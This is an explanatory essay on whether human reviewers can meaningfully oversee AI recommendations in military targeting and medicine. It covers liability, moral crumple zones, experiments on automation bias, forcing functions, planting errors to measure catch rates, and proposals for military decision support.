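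A change in the US military's targeting doctrine could matter more than new definitions. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision that the military approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine says that a human initiates actions in current systems, and describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would replace management by consent with management by exception. It adds that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems".

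The passage is in a chapter about the future and does not authorise any particular weapon. The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

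### Anthropic's two limits

In an AI strategy issued in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the military to adopt AI quickly and to seek contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of companies' models. Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was already using, refused to drop its bans on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon argued that the law and its own commanders should set the limits on military operations, and that a supplier should not have a veto. A military that depends on a company's software has reason to worry that the company might refuse a request during a war. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a person. In February the government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a risk to the military's supply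 chain. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

"Any lawful use" would be a weak restriction on autonomous weapons, because no US statute bans them. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, so the department can rewrite it, and Trump has since told it in a memorandum to consider doing so. A contract gives the company some say over later changes, but only for its own model, and the military can buy another.

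The dispute also covered fewer uses than the public argument might suggest. Anthropic's limit concerned weapons that attack without a person's decision. It did not rule out Claude helping people choose targets, and the military had added the model to Maven for that kind of work. Neither side's position would have required the person approving Maven's suggestions to spend more time on them or to know why the software had made them.

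### Two more years in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. According to Just Security, disagreement about how to define autonomous weapons has been a major obstacle. The United Nations had called for a legally binding agreement by 2026, but the review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 gave states two more years to develop an instrument and did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

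The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2021. It wants to ban those whose effects their users cannot adequately predict, and those that target people. For the rest, it proposes limits on the types of target, the area and duration of use, and the number of attacks. It would also require human supervision so that someone can intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

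More than 100 states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, have supported a binding treaty. The United States has preferred national measures and non-binding principles, and Russia has argued that existing law is enough. India has also opposed a new treaty at this stage. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few opponents can stop an agreement that most members want.

China has supported a ban on a narrow category of weapons. Its 2018 paper listed their features, one of which was that nobody could stop them once they had started. Under that definition, a weapon with a stop button would fall outside the ban, even if the operator had only three seconds to press it. The Red Cross's proposal is stricter because the supervisor must be able to intervene in time, though a treaty would still have to specify how much time and information the supervisor needs.

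The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so a treaty could have little effect on targeting software. If Lavender puts a man's name on a list and an officer approves the bombing after 20 seconds, a person has intervened. The existing law on verifying targets would still determine whether the officer had checked enough.

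## Who is held responsible when a person approves a machine's recommendation?

In medicine, the doctor who approves a machine's recommendation is usually legally responsible for it. In war, an officer who approves a mistaken target may not be guilty of a crime if he honestly believed the machine, though his country can still owe compensation. The people who chose the system, set its thresholds and decided how much time reviewers would get often had more control over the result, but their decisions are harder to connect to a particular injury or death.

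### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident over which she had little control, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the front of a car, which is designed to crumple in a crash and absorb the force so that the driver is protected. In an automated system, the operator can instead end up protecting the machine.

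One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, so the autopilot switched off and left the pilots without some of the usual protections against dangerous manoeuvres. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by pointing the nose down. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

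Elish accepts that the pilots made mistakes but argues that the design made those mistakes more likely. The controls gave neither pilot any physical sign that the other was steering the opposite way. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, only to start again each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus already knew that the sensors could freeze and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

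US regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it does so and the handover still goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its screen showed that they had received none. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way to see the fault, and that investigators had months to trace it before the public heard about the accidents.

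Her concept is also a poor fit for the Patriot shootdown of the British Tornado. Officials cleared the crew and listed technical and procedural causes without holding any particular designer or commander responsible.

### What is the person there to do?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that lawmakers have created a similar problem. He examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents on government algorithms, such as those that estimate for judges the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. These policies assume that a person can oversee the algorithm, but Green concluded from experiments that people mostly can't do so reliably. Requiring oversight can therefore make a faulty tool seem acceptable. If the tool then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to oversee it.

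Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. An agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved this justification.

He is too pessimistic about what people can do with some systems. Intensive care staff at LDS Hospital, for example, refused most of the ventilator program's incorrect instructions. But this example supports his proposal, because the hospital had measured how well its staff caught errors. Utah's prescription pilot has mainly measured how often doctors agree with the software, which would not meet his standard. The requirement for public approval would be hard to apply to a secret targeting system, though review by a legislative committee with access to classified test results could partly replace it.

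Evidence that human oversight works also has to specify what the oversight is for. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine kinds of role, including correcting errors, justifying decisions, protecting people's dignity, providing accountability and adding friction to a process. A person can succeed at one and fail at another. The Cigna doctor who reportedly signed 50 denials in ten seconds put a name on each decision, which may help with accountability, but she could not have corrected many errors. An officer who has to wait ten minutes before approving a strike adds friction, even if he learns nothing more about the target.

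Crootof and colleagues call lawmakers' usual mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker sees that people handle unusual cases well and algorithms handle them badly, so he adds a person and assumes the combination will have the strengths of both. If that person is there to provide accountability but has no real power to correct errors, the result is especially unfair, and her employer has created a moral crumple zone, whether or not anyone intended it.

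### Following or rejecting advice in malpractice law

To win a malpractice case, a patient must generally show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, breached it, and injured her as a result. Courts traditionally judged a breach by what other doctors customarily did. Some now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done in the circumstances. A computer's recommendation is one of those circumstances, but following it is not a complete defence.

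In the United States, a lay jury often decides whether the doctor was negligent, after hearing experts hired by each side. German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often settles the matter.

In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen warned that malpractice law could discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because standard treatment is legally the safest choice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this on 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI system about her chemotherapy. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 milligrams every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants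 rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new participants, including doctors at German hospitals. The table shows the average ratings by the dose the patient received. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

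| Dose given | AI recommended | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Unusual | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

In 2020, following the AI system's advice raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose she gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. A doctor who gave five times the standard dose on the AI system's advice therefore seemed more reasonable than one who rejected that advice and gave the standard dose.

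Tobia and colleagues expected the legal advantage of accepting AI advice to grow as such systems became more common. Three years later, the advantage was much smaller among Americans, with the AI system's agreement adding 0.42 points. The two surveys recruited people through different companies, so attitudes may have changed less than the results suggest. Tacconelli and colleagues correctly emphasise that the overall pattern was the same, but a doctor worried about lawsuits would also care that the penalty for disagreeing with the AI system had shrunk.

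Participants also reached these ratings very differently from how jurors reach a verdict. They read a short description of a single case, heard no competing experts and did not discuss the case with other jurors.

### The radiologist who disagreed

In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people which side they would take in a lawsuit over each of two hypothetical cases (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death.

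The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group read nothing about AI. The others read that an AI system had or had not found the abnormality, and some also learned how often the system was wrong. The table gives the reported results for the brain bleed.

| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
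| AI also missed it, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but she was much more likely to lose if the AI system had been right. The difference between 56% and 50% could be due to chance, since each condition had only about 260 people. Bernstein said that seeing error rates also made participants more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted the AI system.

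Hindsight may explain part of the effect. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, lay jurors can see it too and find it hard to excuse a specialist for missing it. An AI system can point out the abnormality to the radiologist before the patient comes to harm. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals keep the system's findings permanently with the images, so a patient's lawyer could show the jury what the radiologist dismissed.

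Whether people held the radiologist responsible also depended on how many times she read the scan. In a 2026 follow-up with 282 people, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the AI system again found a bleed that the radiologist missed. Nearly 75% of participants thought she had failed in her duty if she read the scan only once, after the system had flagged it, compared with 53% if she had also read it before seeing the system's result. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second reading would protect her when the system misses the abnormality too.

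### Why agreeing can be the safer choice

"If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," said Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies. A doctor who agrees with a false alarm usually causes an unnecessary test, which is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed bleed.

Suppose a radiologist normally orders a further scan if she thinks there is at least a 4% chance of a bleed. An AI flag raises her chance of losing a lawsuit over a missed bleed from 56% to 75%. If she considers only her own legal risk, her threshold for ordering the scan should fall to about 3% (4 × 56 / 75). She would then go along with some flags that she believes are 97% likely to be false. This would cause patients anxiety and extra tests, though a few would benefit because the flag was right.

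The pressure to follow the software's recommendations could increase as it improves. Crootof and colleagues describe an argument by Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau that following a sufficiently accurate program may become the standard of care. A doctor who overruled it would then be liable for any resulting harm. Hospitals would still employ doctors to make the decision, but the doctors would defer to the program more often and gradually lose the skill to disagree with it.

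Doctors don't necessarily respond this way. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a study of chest X-ray software in Britain's National Health Service, found that some radiologists were at first wary of disagreeing with the software but soon became comfortable overriding it. They had the patient's history and earlier images, which the software didn't use. NHS hospitals also generally pay malpractice claims against the doctors they employ, which may have made disagreement less frightening.

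### Vendors that accept the risk

When software gives bad advice, the maker has often been harder to sue than the doctor. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* notes that traditional legal doctrine places liability on clinicians, and that it is difficult to prove what caused an error when nobody can inspect the software's reasoning. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, an older article on the UK and Ireland, reports that courts had seemed reluctant to hold developers liable. *Humans Outside the Loop* points out that contracts can also limit what developers owe if the product fails. In a European survey of radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected radiologists to bear the legal responsibility for an AI error, and another 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer.

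Some companies whose systems act without a doctor have accepted more of the risk. Doctronic, which runs Utah's prescription pilot, has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI system, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz promised that "we will take the risk" (Salivio, 2026, *Utah tests AI to renew prescriptions without doctors*). Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the eye-screening system IDx-DR, has argued that makers of such systems should be liable for the systems' errors. His company also took out malpractice insurance.

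A company has a financial reason to look for its system's mistakes if it pays for them, but less reason if the system is advisory and the doctor who approves the advice pays instead. In some cases, a patient harmed by a fully automatic system might therefore have a clearer legal claim than a patient harmed by one that a doctor supervises.

Insurance doesn't guarantee that the patient gets any money. A policy has limits, and she would still have to prove that the renewal caused her injury. As long as Doctronic's doctors approve each prescription, the company and its insurer could also dispute how much of the fault was the software's.

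### What an officer has to know to be guilty

In war, responsibility depends much more on what the person believed. An attack on civilians is a war crime only if the attacker acted with a guilty state of mind. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness, meaning consciously accepting the risk of hitting civilians, could be enough. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, which many lawyers think excludes recklessness. Under either standard, carelessness alone is not enough for this crime.

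Suppose three officers approve strikes on the same school. The first knows that it is a school and is guilty under either standard. The second sees a warning that the file is ten years old and approves anyway, which a court might consider reckless. The third sees a file that lists the building as a naval facility, with no warning that the file is out of date, and approves the strike in 20 seconds. He may have been negligent, but he probably lacked the state of mind that a conviction requires.

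A targeting program that shows how uncertain its recommendations are creates evidence against an officer who ignores that uncertainty, so hiding it can help protect the officer.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a court can hold a commander criminally responsible for crimes that subordinates commit. It generally has to find that the commander had effective control over them, knew or should have known about the crime, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. If the officer who approved a strike honestly trusted the software, he may have committed no crime for which his commander could be held responsible in this way. The software cannot count as the subordinate who committed the crime, because it has no state of mind for a court to judge. Prosecutors could still charge the commander directly if he ordered the attack knowing that the target was civilian.

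### Applying this to Minab

In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo wrote that although failing to verify a target is not in itself a war crime, a gross failure can help to prove that the attackers intended to hit civilians or consciously accepted the risk. She considered the failure at Minab so obvious, and its result so foreseeable, that those responsible would find it difficult to argue otherwise.

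That conclusion seems too strong without evidence of what each person knew. If officials ignored warnings that the intelligence was outdated, as CNN's sources said, a prosecutor could argue they were reckless. If staff assumed that Maven would flag old data, as officials told the Los Angeles Times, they may only have been negligent. The UN mission judged that the failure went beyond negligence, but a criminal court would still need proof of what a particular officer knew.

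Bo thought AI was unlikely to have been the main cause. She argued that if planners did use it, failing to set it up with recent data would itself have violated their duty to take feasible precautions. The legal scholar Natali Gbele argued similarly in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) that commanders have to assess the system's reliability as well as the target, and that a human approver is not enough if the information comes from an opaque or poorly tested program. She cited the argument that military staff could feasibly have checked the building, because journalists identified it as a school from public sources.

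Gbele also objected to the internal US description of the strike as "human error" because it overlooks how software may have shaped the earlier stages of the decision. Elish likewise argues that when accidents are blamed on "human error", the phrase usually means the operator's error and leaves out the designers'.

A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces even if no individual soldier is guilty of a crime, and it can breach the duty to verify targets without intending to harm anyone. The United States could therefore owe compensation for Minab even if every officer involved honestly believed that the school was a military building.

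Collecting that compensation is difficult because international courts usually need a state's consent to hear a case against it. After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. They settled in 1996, and the US agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability. A payment like this helps the families but does not identify who made the mistake.

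### Is there really a gap?

Philosophers call it a "responsibility gap" when a machine causes harm and nobody seems properly responsible. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes "meaningful human control" as an attempt to close such gaps by specifying how much influence and awareness a person must have. A common reply is that the gap appears only if we look for the responsible person among the machine's operators, since somebody chose to use the machine, set its thresholds and decided how many people would review its output. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability to the people outside the loop who make choices like these.

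These people can know more about the likely harm than the person who approves each case. In the earlier example of a lower minimum score for Lavender, each added man an officer reviews has a 30% chance of being a civilian. A commander who has seen the error rates and lowers the minimum score can be practically certain that the list will contain hundreds of civilians, although he doesn't know which ones.

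However, a prosecutor would have to connect the commander's decision to particular attacks, and the commander could reply that he expected reviewers to remove civilians from the recommended targets. The strength of that defence should depend on whether he gave the reviewers enough time and information to do so.

Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum on another difficulty, the "problem of many hands". One person may leave two databases unconnected, another may cut the team that checks for civilians, and a third may demand a faster campaign. Each decision might be defensible by itself, and none of the three people may foresee the combined effect.

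The reply is therefore right that responsible people exist, but they aren't necessarily criminally liable. Civil courts and employers can do more, because they can penalise negligence without proof that anyone intended harm. They can also hold an organisation liable for what its staff did together.

### Records that reach beyond the approver

To hold these people to account, an investigator would need records of the decisions behind the system as well as the final approval.

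| What the investigator needs to know | Record that could show it |
|---|---|
| What the approver saw | A saved copy of the screen, including the age of the data and any warnings |
| Whether she had time to check | Time spent on the case, cases per shift, and targets for speed or agreement |
| Whether she could realistically refuse | Earlier refusals and how managers responded |
| Who accepted the expected errors | Test results, the chosen threshold, and the names of those who approved it |
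| Who knew about problems | Complaints and corrections, with the names of the managers who received them |

Software can easily record that an officer clicked "accept" at 3:14, but it won't record the meeting where her superiors chose the threshold. A log of clicks alone could therefore make the moral crumple zone worse by preserving the evidence against the approver and omitting the people who had more control.

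Courts can order organisations to produce the other records, but this may take years. In the UnitedHealth case, the order for documents about how the company evaluated and paid its reviewers came more than two years after the families sued. Military records are harder to obtain because many are classified. Bo suggests better decision logs, possibly with blockchain technology, which makes it easy to detect tampering with a record. But victims would benefit only if someone independent of the military could read the logs.

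## Which measures keep human review effective?

Researchers have not found a measure that reliably makes people catch a machine's mistakes. Asking people for their own answer before they see the advice has helped in some experiments but not in others, and explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive. The most useful measure for an institution is probably to plant known errors among the real cases, because this shows how many its reviewers catch. The main proposals for military decision support are plausible but were published without trial results.

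### Answering before the machine does

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that makes a person pause before accepting an answer. Aviation checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" in medicine are early examples, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Advisory software can delay its recommendation, prompt users for their own judgement first, or prompt them for a reason before accepting a decision.

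Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested such designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient that contained the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient in 75% of meals. In some conditions its suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation, while the forcing designs delayed the suggestion or made participants answer first.

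| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs helped participants resist wrong suggestions, but participants with no AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. On a stricter measure, which also required choosing the best replacement, the share who followed the AI's error fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance.

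Forcing also made almost no difference to accuracy across all the meals. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that accuracy on the other three quarters fell from about 72% to 67%, as participants rejected more good suggestions. That fall may also be due to chance. But if the same rates held for an AI that was wrong in only 5% of cases, forcing would add about one right answer per 100 cases and lose about five. Forcing would still be worthwhile if accepting a bad recommendation did far more harm than rejecting a good one.

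Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, but not more mentally demanding. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in high-stakes work to tolerate the extra friction better than consumers, who tend to abandon such systems. The designs also helped some participants more than others. On the stricter measure, people who enjoy demanding mental work improved from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong, while the others' improvement, from 3% to 6%, was not significant.

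*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements about whether psychiatric patients might become violent.

### Does the order matter for doctors?

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US doctors to see a GPT-4 system's opinion either before or after giving their own. The doctors who answered first scored 75% on difficult written cases with conventional resources alone, and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion and revising their answers. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but the AI-first group did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

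Doctors who answered first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the AI-first group. This difference was not statistically significant either, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the procedure.

The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so the trial can't show which order makes doctors better at rejecting bad advice. Answering first also leaves a record of what the doctor thought before the AI influenced her. After doctors in that group saw the AI's opinion, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. A hospital could use such records to measure how often its staff abandon a right answer.

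The doctor's answer should stay hidden from the AI until the AI has given its own opinion. In one trial, doctors pasted their answers in along with the case, and the system was supposed to analyse the case independently before considering them. The transcripts suggested that it used the doctors' answers in its analysis anyway. If so, when the AI agreed with a doctor, it may have been repeating her own opinion.

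Even a reviewer's real agreement with an AI can mislead. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants, reports a risk whether the person or the AI answers first. People who see the AI's answer first are more likely to go along with it, while people who answer first may stop checking once the AI agrees with them.

### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

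Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Users may trust a system simply because it gives an explanation. Complicated explanations are tiring to check, and very simple ones can be particularly misleading when the AI is wrong.

The effort of checking may account for much of the conflicting evidence on whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI. In five experiments with 731 participants, described in *AI Watchdog*, they did so only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues, who ran the experiments, suggest in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that an earlier study found no benefit because one of its tasks was easy to do without help and the explanations for a harder one were too complicated.

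A doctor can look up one abnormal laboratory value in seconds, so an explanation that points to it is much easier to check than a long diagnostic argument. Withholding part of an explanation to make people think seems to work less well than giving all of it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, on finding shortest routes and correcting text, in which partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

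Several of the studies Romeo and Conti review propose that software should display how uncertain its recommendations are, but the review presents this as a promising idea, not a tested remedy. Suppose a program assigns 98% confidence to 900 recommendations and 70% to another 100, and that these figures are accurate. About 18 recommendations in the first group and 30 in the second will be wrong. A reviewer who concentrates on the second group checks a tenth of the recommendations, which contain 30 of the 48 errors. She will probably accept the other 18 without checking closely, because the display shows high confidence in them. If the program's confidence is badly calibrated, or if faults in the data don't lower it, the display could direct her attention to the wrong cases.

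### Training and unaided practice

Training in the task itself seems to protect people better than general lessons about AI. Romeo and Conti describe a wound care study in which people with specific training in the field were less likely to agree with false AI recommendations. People who chose such training may have differed in other ways, but the result is plausible because the trained participants were better able to judge the wound for themselves. In the trial described earlier, a 20-hour AI course did not prevent errors among doctors who received flawed ChatGPT advice.

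Warnings about errors may help a little. In an experiment on choosing job candidates, also in Romeo and Conti's review, people who knew that the system could be wrong checked its output more thoroughly. A similar warning had little effect on Skitka's students.

Regular unaided practice is the obvious remedy for skill loss, but the evidence for it is mainly that skills decline. It also harms some patients when the software is good. Judging by the colonoscopy trial described earlier, doctors who switched the AI off for 100 of every 1,000 patients would miss adenomas in about 14 people whom the software would have helped. Practising on recordings avoids this harm, although it trains doctors only to spot adenomas, not to handle the camera. The hospital could also use the recordings to check whether a doctor's unaided performance was falling.

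### Planting errors to measure how many reviewers catch

Airport security has long faced a similar problem. Screeners examine thousands of bags and almost never see a bomb, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. Many countries therefore require threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports it learns at once that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

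Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also improve the search for real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among L-shapes, and only 10% of the displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays, many of which contained a T, and told students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the real Ts. They raised few false alarms and took about 8% longer to decide that a T was absent.

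In a second experiment with two kinds of target, students improved mainly at finding the kind that the researchers planted more often. A hospital that plants only wrong drug names might therefore help its pharmacists notice wrong names but do little to help them notice wrong doses. The students were also searching for letters without any advice, so the improvement may not carry over to rejecting a plausible recommendation.

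Planted errors are valuable even if they don't improve anyone's performance, because they yield a catch rate, the share of known errors that reviewers reject. An acceptance rate can't show this. Suppose a hospital plants 100 wrong recommendations and its reviewers catch 60. The catch rate is 60%, and the usual formula gives the margin of error:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.096

If a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between about 50% and 70%. If they catch six of ten, the range is 30% to 90%, which is almost useless for judging one person. A reviewer who gets one planted error a day needs about five months of working days to reach 100. Ten reviewers could reach 100 together in two weeks, but the result would describe the department rather than any one of them.

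The hospital can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors got through. If the reviewers correctly rejected 30 real errors in the same period and caught 60% of all errors, there were about 50 errors, and about 20 reached patients. That last number would be about 13 if the catch rate were 70%, and about 30 if it were 50%. The test should also include recommendations known to be correct, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

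Planting errors to test reviewers works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) that some of the fake threats inserted into baggage scans look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. If reviewers learn to recognise planted errors, their catch rate on those will overstate the share of real errors they catch. The most realistic test cases are real errors that an earlier reviewer missed.

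A planted error must also never take effect. If a nurse approves a planted overdose, the software has to stop the order before it reaches the pump. A false target in a live military queue would be far more dangerous, because an officer might act on it through another system or by telephone. Exercises with copied files would be safer, though officers may be more careful when they know it is an exercise.

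### Time, caseload and the power to stop

An institution's rules largely determine whether a capable reviewer can do the job. In *Human review*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, advises organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload, make them independent enough to influence senior managers, and log each override with its reasons. It also suggests optional "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information, which resemble planted errors. The ICO gives no evidence that these measures raise the catch rate.

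The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, attaches a legal consequence to nominal review. In an example from its *Meaningful human involvement*, software rates job applicants red, amber or green. A manager has been trained to review every score, but only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated decisions, despite the manager's nominal authority. UK data protection law restricts such decisions when they have significant effects.

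A minimum time per case gives a reviewer time to think but doesn't ensure that she uses it. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, participants abandoned right answers after wrong advice just as often without a ten-second time limit as with one. Becker and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a forced delay before answering didn't stop people missing rare targets. A tired reviewer could spend the delay looking at her phone. A limit on the number of cases per reviewer is probably more useful, because managers must then either hire more people or act on fewer recommendations.

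Managers also have to stop punishing justified disagreement. Cigna's scorecards recorded speed, and naviHealth reportedly set a target for agreement with the algorithm. An institution that plants errors could reward reviewers for catching them, and could judge a refusal by what the reviewer knew at the time, even if the machine later turned out to be right. Just telling people that they are responsible doesn't seem to help. Romeo and Conti found no empirical support for using accountability alone as a remedy, and it had no significant effect in the experiment on job candidates.

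Many organisations examine overrides and ignore approvals, although the harmful errors are among the approvals. In the opening example of 1,000 recommendations, the careful reviewer wrongly approved 10 and the tired one 40. A specialist who independently rechecked 500 of each reviewer's approvals would expect to find about five errors by the careful reviewer and 21 by the tired one. Requiring a written reason only for refusals makes approval the easier choice. Asking for a reason on a random sample of approvals would reduce the difference in effort.

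Finally, somebody near the work needs the authority to stop the system. If reviewers can only reject one case at a time, one reviewer may keep rejecting errors caused by a fault while colleagues approve other errors from the same fault. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance on a fallback, such as returning to manual decisions while developers repair the fault. A manual fallback works only if the institution still has enough people who can do the job by hand.

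### Three proposals for military decision support

Annett and Giordano propose a model called Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm, in the second part of their essay for the National Defense University in April 2026. The views are their own, not the university's. The model has five levels of autonomy, and commanders would move between them according to the mission and its risks. A human would have to approve the next step whenever an operation reached a defined escalation threshold, and the system would provide transparent outputs and decision logs that auditors could examine.

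The essay doesn't say where the thresholds should be, which is the difficult part. It would also allow more autonomy, with safeguards, in time-sensitive operations, where a person often has the least chance to notice a mistake.

CSET's proposals focus on the people and units that use the software. Commanders would specify when, where and for what purpose staff may use it. Operators involved in lethal operations would have to pass examinations, and units would go through regular certification. Each unit would have a "Responsible AI Officer" to record the system's flaws and users' mistakes, much as the armed forces already record accidents.

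The third proposal comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend its directive on autonomous weapons to software that recommends targets. One named person would be accountable for each engagement involving such software, and operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. The paper also recommends legal reviews, readable records of the model's reasoning, more research on security, and tests under time pressure in simulated "military ranges."

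None of the three proposals reports a trial of its measures. CSET's plan would probably be the easiest to introduce, because the armed forces have long reported accidents and are familiar with certification from other equipment. The IAPS requirement for review is the strictest and the most expensive. If 1,000 targets a day each needed ten minutes of review at each of four stages, the reviews would take about 667 hours, or 83 eight-hour shifts. Without those staff, naming an accountable person could create another moral crumple zone. Records of the model's reasoning would help investigators, but an officer who reads them before a strike may be persuaded by them even when they are wrong.

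The simulated ranges are the most promising part because testers could safely plant false targets there and count how many the staff reject. Neither CSET nor IAPS makes a minimum rejection rate for these false targets a condition of use. Adding one would let an inspector check whether a requirement for "careful" review is met.

War on the Rocks suggests using a second AI system as a "red team" to challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds before the commander decides. This could help if the second system had different information. If both systems relied on the database that listed the Minab school as a military site, the second would be unlikely to catch the error.

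### Dropping the review of each case

If reviewers catch few errors even under better conditions, an institution can stop asking them to approve each case and instead control the system as a whole. It would test the software without a reviewer, limit what the software may do, monitor its results and shut it down if the results got worse. Regulators treat closed-loop devices this way, and the approach avoids presenting human approval as a safeguard when it provides little protection.

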